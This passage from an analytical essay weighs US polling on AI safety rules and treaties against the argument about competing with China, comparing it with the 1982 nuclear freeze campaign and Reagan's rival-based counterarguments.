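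The 2019 survey presented voters with a similar objection, that treaties "tie our hands" and stop the United States from using its technological advantages to build a superior arsenal. Forty-five percent found this convincing, including 58 percent of Republicans. Even so, 83 percent wanted to continue having arms-control treaties with Russia, including at least 80 percent each of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

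### International AI rules without China

The most detailed recent poll question on an AI agreement was about one that would not bind China. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards in June 2026, the argument in favor was about coordinating with allies, and China came up only in the argument against. The results, 55 percent in support and 26 percent opposed, therefore don't show how many people would support or oppose a deal with China.

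Three domestic proposals in the same survey, also presented with arguments for and against, had more support than international standards, from 59 to 71 percent. The difference was largest among Republicans, 49 percent of whom supported international standards, while 66 percent supported a formal safety review. China may not be the main reason for the difference, because opponents of international standards also warned that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies.

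The same voters were more willing to restrain China without its consent. Sixty-four percent supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16 percent opposed them. Among Republicans, support was 72 percent, 23 points higher than for shared standards. Some Republicans may worry about China but prefer denying it technology to signing a treaty.

Responses also differed by party in the Fox News poll of May 2026, in which voters split almost evenly on coordinating AI regulation with other countries. Balara reports that six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently. This question also did not name the other countries.

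A treaty with an enforcement agency drew much more support in a survey by the University of Maryland group that ran the 2019 nuclear study. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 74 percent of 1,202 adults wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was similar among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent).

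People had first read that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. At least 60 percent found that argument convincing, so at least 34 percent must have been convinced by it and still wanted the treaty. This is good evidence that people can accept the argument about a rival and still support an enforceable agreement. But many people object to autonomous weapons for other reasons, and may not feel the same way about a limit on commercial AI. Support had also fallen from 81 percent in March 2024, and the sample came from opt-in panels.

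### National and international authority in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the conjoint experiment by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, included a choice between national and international rules. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal combined three features at random:

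- its purpose, which was to strengthen either safety or innovation
- its authors, who were either governments or technology firms
- its level, which was either national or international

Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and also rated both. The researchers compared the share of national proposals that people chose with the share of international ones. They call each share a marginal mean, written E[*Y* | level = international] for international proposals, where *Y* is 1 if the person chose the proposal and 0 if not.

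Across the seven countries, people chose international proposals about 3 points more often than national ones. The gap between safety and innovation was about 12 points. Both gaps would be larger if they excluded pairs in which the two proposals shared the feature being compared, which happened about 43 percent of the time. The 3-point gap implies that when one proposal was national and the other international, about 53 percent of people chose the international one.

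That preference is small, and fatigue or practice may have affected it. It was almost 3 points larger in the last group of questions people answered than in the first, a difference about as large as the average preference.

The preference was also absent in the two leading AI powers. Americans had no clear preference, which fits the even split in the Fox poll, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest, plausibly, that national competitive positions influence opinion. But the proposals did not say which countries would take part or whether anyone would check compliance. An American might have pictured an agreement with Britain and Japan, and a Chinese respondent rules written in Washington. Their answers don't show what they would think of a treaty that bound both countries equally.

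People favored international rules more strongly for warfare than for the workplace or policing. A rival's participation also matters most in warfare, so respondents may have considered it without being prompted.

### Whom Americans would trust

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report more results from the 2025 RAND survey in which most Americans valued leadership in AI. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

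The researchers conclude that many Americans trust multiparty and international bodies despite seeing AI as a competition. The data only partly support this, since a public-private partnership could be entirely American and a multinational one could include only allies. The question was also about who would run the systems, not who should limit them.

Survey respondents who were more worried about Chinese leadership leaned toward the US government, but the results don't show that worry made them less likely to choose international bodies. Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, which estimates how a factor changes the odds of choosing each institution over "none of the above" while holding other factors constant. Each extra point of concern on a 10-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the US government by e^0.135, or about 1.14. For multinational partnerships the figure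 was about 0.96, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

The Future of Life Institute found that international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the public's top three choices to decide how superhuman AI develops. Technology companies came fourth. This suggests that the public trusts scientists, but that trust may not extend to an agreement that depends on the Chinese government.

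### Conservative men who wanted a binding agreement

Among the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups who worried that nothing would bind China, most supported a binding international agreement. Their worry seems to have been a reason to include China rather than to reject restraint.

Focus groups are good for discovering this kind of reasoning. A poll respondent who opposes an American law because of China gives the same answer as one who dislikes all regulation, whereas in a focus group each can explain why. But focus groups are small and not randomly sampled, so they can't show how common a view is. Engagious gives no counts, so "most of these males" could mean three men out of four. Participants also hear one another's opinions, and these men had just listened to messages about the dangers of AI.

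The policies in the messages included tighter export controls on AI chips but no treaty. The men may have thought of an agreement themselves, or a moderator may have suggested it. If a moderator did, their support is weaker evidence. A pollster could find out how many people share their view by asking opponents of an American pause whether they would support one that also bound China.

### Whether mutual wording answers the argument

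If a proposed policy is mutual, a poll question can accurately describe it that way. But the wording also assumes China's consent, which no American voter or politician can provide. In the threshold model, a respondent who assumes China will keep the agreement sets *q* to 1 and should support it whenever *G* is above zero, however large the loss from being cheated.

If asked to estimate *q* themselves, most Americans would not set it to 1. America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, including 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Only 4 percent trusted it a great deal. Since 50 percent still favored American limits afterward, at least 24 percent of the public wanted limits while distrusting China to keep an agreement. As with the Soviet Union, people often support restraint while distrusting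 the rival.

A phrase such as "a treaty with China" leaves out how each side would check the other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China each do their own verification with satellites and other remote sensing. Using language from the ABM Treaty, it bars each side from interfering with the other's monitoring, and it adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that researchers have yet to examine many practical questions in detail, which makes it hard to judge what is feasible. A pollster who calls an AI treaty "verifiable" is therefore asking respondents to assume that verification would work, which specialists were still studying in 2025.

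It is also uncertain whether China would sign. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead rival countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, even without trust between them, as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful to themselves. But part of its evidence is American opinion, including support of about 60 percent for a six-month pause, which is a poor guide to Chinese intentions. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored slower development at the 2026 World Economic Forum but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

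A Chinese refusal would not make offering a treaty a mistake, but the public would then be judging a different policy. In the 2019 nuclear survey, 82 percent supported a mutual limit but only a third of voters favored a unilateral American cut, so a president could not assume the same support for cutting alone after talks failed. Polls on mutual restraint can justify seeking an agreement, but they are weak evidence for restraint without one.

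None of these AI polls asked about a superintelligence treaty that China had signed. A split-sample experiment could test this with four versions of the same ban: one binding only the United States, one binding both countries, one binding both with inspections, and one adding that experts disagree about whether inspections would catch violations. The rise in support from the first version to the second would show how much binding China adds, and the rise from the second to the third would show how much inspections add. A drop from the third to the fourth would show how much of that support had depended on assuming that inspections work. The experiment would need roughly 6,000 respondents to detect differences of 5 points.

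## Leaders, parties and campaigns that use the rival argument

In a campaign, voters hear the argument about a rival repeatedly, along with the other side's reply. This happened with the Freeze in the fall of 1982, when about a third of the country's voters had a freeze measure on their ballots.

### The freeze referendums of 1982

New Jersey's measure, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* prints in full, asked voters to support a mutual US-Soviet freeze and to urge their government to propose it to Moscow. Both countries would immediately agree to a verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, "as a first step toward mutual, balanced reduction." The government would apply the money saved "to human needs and tax reduction." The nonbinding referendum passed overwhelmingly in every county.

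This offer was more attractive than the one in most polls. The word "balanced" could reassure voters who worried about Soviet strength, although it described the later reductions, not the freeze. The tax cut could also appeal to voters who had no opinion on missiles.

*A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study drawing on Reagan White House files, reports that eight of the nine states that voted on nuclear freeze measures in November 1982 approved them, with Arizona the exception. Wisconsin had approved one in September, bringing the year's total to nine of ten. California, President Reagan's home state, approved its measure by only 52 percent to 48.

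The actor Charlton Heston told Californians in a television advertisement that the Soviet Union would not honor a freeze, that nobody could verify one, and that a freeze would weaken the American deterrent and encourage Soviet aggression. Supporters of the freeze spent about $2 million on advertising, including a commercial in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon bet matches in a poker game with gasoline on the floor.

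National polls in 1982 averaged about 72 percent for a freeze and 20 percent against, so supporters made up 78 percent of people with an opinion. California's measure won 52 percent of the vote, 26 points lower, and Heston's argument may account for some of that gap. But people who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, which could explain about 6 points. Californians may also have differed from the rest of the country before the campaign began. The administration worked with opponents of the freeze in every state that voted, yet the New Jersey measure won every county.

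Reagan's aides apparently did not expect to win by argument alone. In April 1982 one of them, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be very difficult to "totally neutralize" the freeze movement and advised against deriding its supporters. Another, James Cicconi, thought the administration would have to adopt the language of a freeze to win over any significant part of the movement. Consistent with that advice, Reagan argued against the movement's freeze that year but endorsed the Jackson-Warner resolution, which put reductions first and a freeze second.

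### The charge of Soviet influence

At a news conference on November 12, ten days after the vote, a reporter asked Reagan for evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement. In his answer, printed in the Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, Reagan said that the Soviets saw an advantage in a movement for a freeze "since they are out ahead," and that foreign agents had helped instigate some of the big demonstrations. He added that the overwhelming majority of people involved were sincere.

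This combined the claim of Soviet superiority with a claim about who was behind the movement. The second claim could reduce support for the movement even among people who rejected the first, since people can like a proposal but distrust those proposing it.

Randall Forsberg replied that the president's main source seemed to be an October 1982 article in Reader's Digest. The article pointed out that the campaign held its founding conference a month after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had mentioned a freeze in a speech. But Forsberg and her allies had published their "Call" almost a year before that, so the speech cannot have been the origin of the campaign. Two Soviets were invited to the conference, where they spoke in public, were unenthusiastic about a freeze, and urged the United States to ratify SALT II instead. Forsberg's reply does not address the alleged agents at the demonstrations,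 about whom Reagan gave no details.

On December 8 and 9, the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White questioned 1,019 registered voters for TIME. Thirty-nine percent agreed that the freeze movement's leaders had been "duped" by foreign Communists, a claim TIME called totally unsupported. Thirty-two percent saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, and 54 percent thought it mostly involved people who had often protested before.

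Many people seem to have judged the policy separately from the movement's leaders. Gallup's November poll found 71 percent in favor of a verifiable freeze. If that figure and the share who thought Communists had duped the leaders both hold for the same population, at least a tenth of the public held both views.

More people were coming to accept Reagan's general case for more weapons. Between October and December, the share of respondents who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself fell from 71 percent to 59, and the share who thought it could safely cut the defense budget fell from 66 to 56. TIME put the margin of error for such comparisons at 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Confidence in Reagan's ability to deal with the Soviet Union fell from 30 percent to 25 over the same period, so greater trust in him probably doesn't explain the shift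 toward his position.

### Freeze support and the 1984 election

Reagan used the argument in his "evil empire" speech to the annual meeting of the National Association of Evangelicals on March 8, 1983, saying he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires." Two months later, Gallup found that 60 percent of evangelicals supported a freeze. This doesn't show that the speech failed, because there was no earlier survey to compare it with. If 75 percent had favored a freeze in February, the speech could have greatly reduced support.

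A Newsweek poll of the general public in March 1982 found 60 percent in favor of a nuclear freeze, although 43 percent had not heard of the Freeze campaign. Support ranged from 71 to 74 percent in later polls that year, averaged 72 percent in 1983, and was 78 percent in a 1984 poll.

Maar writes that popular sentiment for a freeze began to weaken after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. The polls don't support this, though their wording differs and few are from 1984. People may have cared less about the freeze while still favoring it, which wouldn't show up in a question that asked only whether they supported or opposed it.

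Maar gives two main reasons why the freeze did not decide the 1984 election. First, politicians adopted a popular idea and diluted it. The resolution that the House passed on May 5, 1983, was nonbinding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. A week later, Congress authorized money for a new land-based missile, the MX, and the Senate rejected the freeze resolution that fall. Candidates risked almost nothing by supporting the freeze, so voters learned little from their support. Second, the campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, sided with a Democratic Party that was lukewarm about the proposal, and the party's nominee, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue.

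The other reason is Star Wars, the missile defense plan Reagan announced while the House was debating the freeze. Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation had written that with such a defense "it wouldn't matter what the Soviet Union did with its arms." Voters who accepted this no longer had to choose between trusting the Soviets and competing with them in an arms race. In the earlier model, the announcement raised *A*, the value of the alternative to restraint, without changing anyone's opinion of a freeze.

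Both reasons can explain how the freeze lost political force while keeping its support in polls, and neither requires voters to have decided that it would favor the Soviets. Maar has better evidence for the first, because the votes in Congress are on record. The evidence on Star Wars mostly shows what Reagan's allies hoped it would do to the movement, and doesn't show how many freeze supporters it won over. By 1984 Reagan was relying less on the Soviet threat. He spoke of compromise in his speeches that year, and in one he imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple comparing notes about their children.

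### AI polls after Trump rejected a slowdown

On September 13, 2026, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, and he also attacked the people calling for one. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen." Reagan had also questioned both a movement's policy and its origins, but Trump did not say that a foreign government was involved.

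*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters two and three days later. Seventy-three percent of Republicans said their priority for AI was safety, and 18 percent said innovation. Since 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, at least half both approved of him and put safety first.

Many Republicans may not have noticed that they disagree with Trump on AI. Only 42 percent thought he prioritized innovation, while 28 percent thought he prioritized safety and 30 percent were not sure. Forty percent approved of his handling of AI, 18 percent disapproved, and 42 percent had no view. Voters can't follow a leader whose position they don't know, so Republican opinion could still change if Trump repeated the rival argument often enough.

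AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Slightly under half of those polled rated competition with China highly important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

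Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults in the same week. Forty-seven percent wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Sixty-nine percent considered it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least 46 percent therefore wanted companies to slow down or stop and also considered it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how they would rank the two.

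### Measuring the effect of a speech

Since 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast even after Trump had spoken, one might conclude that his argument had failed. But its effect is

*S*₁ − *S*₀,

where *S*₁ is the share who thought so after the remarks and *S*₀ is the share who would have thought so in late September if Trump had said nothing. AP-NORC measured *S*₁. *S*₀ could have been 64 percent, in which case the remarks did nothing, or 74 percent, in which case they did a great deal.

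A poll from early September would not have isolated the effect of Trump's remarks, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown the day before he rejected one. If their warnings had raised the figure by 6 points and his reply had lowered it by 6, the two polls would have matched. Comparing polls from different pollsters is even riskier. Tech Newsday reported in May that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, but it would be a mistake to attribute the 7-point difference to Trump, because it could easily come from the wording or the sample.

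Data centers provide somewhat better evidence, because Trump has long argued that slowing their construction would endanger the American lead over China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same 1,241 people about them in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to a new data center nearby rose from 49 percent to 61. Among Republicans it rose from 39 percent to 54, a change well outside the margin of error of about 8 points.

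The argument about China did not stop members of Trump's own party from turning against data centers, though opposition might have risen further without it. People also have local reasons to object to a data center, such as higher electricity bills, that don't apply to an AI pause.

A researcher could separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the person making it by randomly attributing the same sentence about China to Trump, a Democratic senator or nobody, then asking respondents whether they support a pause.

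### Whether China divides the parties

In the Politico Poll, Americans split over slowing AI development if it might mean falling behind. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Fifty-eight percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters wanted to pause development. Goddard attributes the polarization to fears about China and says that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize leading in AI.

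Other polls don't fit that explanation well. In March 2026, a survey of 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk and 33 percent said strict regulation was. Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats about too little regulation.

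| Poll | Position | Rival in the question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | None | 76% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | None | 80% | 58% |
| Politico, September 2026, from Landymore | Development should pause | None, as reported | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) |
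| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | None | 80% | 73% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public matters more than innovation | None | 83% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful approach is better than racing to be first | Other countries | 75% | 75% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | China | 42% | 48% |

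The parties differed most on questions that mention no rival, so they can disagree without one being named. The two questions that mention a rival produced no gap or a slight reversal. But these are different questions, so the table doesn't show that naming a rival narrows the gap between the parties.

Both 22-point gaps come from questions about how things are going under a Republican president. Some Republicans may take "the government has done too little" as a criticism of Trump and answer accordingly. When pollsters asked only about priorities, the gap was 6 or 7 points.

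In Pew Research Center's June survey, the parties differ by 20 points in the share who call American leadership over China extremely or very important. If people with that view were 20 points less likely to support a pause, the difference would explain 4 points (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04) of the 14-point gap on a pause in the Politico Poll. To explain the whole gap, the view would have to reduce support by 70 points, far more than any AI poll or experiment described so far suggests. The estimate is rough because it treats everyone in Pew's top two categories alike and equates each party with its candidate's voters. Views on China are probably one cause of the gap, along with different beliefs about the danger and different opinions of Trump.

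AI is still less partisan than most issues. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports whether people thought Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. The gap is very large, but a question that names two presidential candidates mostly measures what people think of the candidates.

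### Support for safeguards and votes

Five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 2 percent named AI the country's biggest issue, and another 2 percent named it the second biggest. Cost of living was first or second for 45 percent.

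A person's view of AI changes their vote only if they care enough about it, see a difference between the candidates on it, and would otherwise have chosen the other candidate. If 71 percent of the 4 percent who named AI want stricter safeguards, they make up about 3 percent of voters. If a quarter of them switched candidates over AI, 0.7 percent of all votes would switch and the margin would change by about 1.4 points, which could decide a close race but not many others.

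Voters may not see much difference between the parties either. Quinnipiac found that 42 percent thought the Democrats would do a better job on AI, 29 percent chose the Republicans, and 13 percent volunteered that there was no difference. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, at 23 and 21 percent, with 39 percent trusting neither. The results probably differ because Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer "no difference", while AP-NORC seems to have offered "neither" as an answer. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of both parties favored federal AI regulation in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Candidates of either party therefore have a reason to endorse safeguards, and where both do, voters have no reason to prefer one of them on this issue.

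The July survey may understate how much AI matters to voters. People who named cost of living could have been thinking of electricity bills near a data center, and those who named jobs could have been thinking of automation. Claims Journal describes AI as a key issue in the midterms for these reasons, and many candidates from both parties ran against its expansion. Candidates who respond to these voters by talking about China don't address their main complaint.

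Voters who support a policy may still elect someone who opposes it. Californians approved the nuclear freeze on the same day they elected Pete Wilson, who had campaigned against it, to the US Senate. They could vote on the freeze by itself in the referendum, but in the Senate race they had to weigh it against everything else they wanted from a senator.
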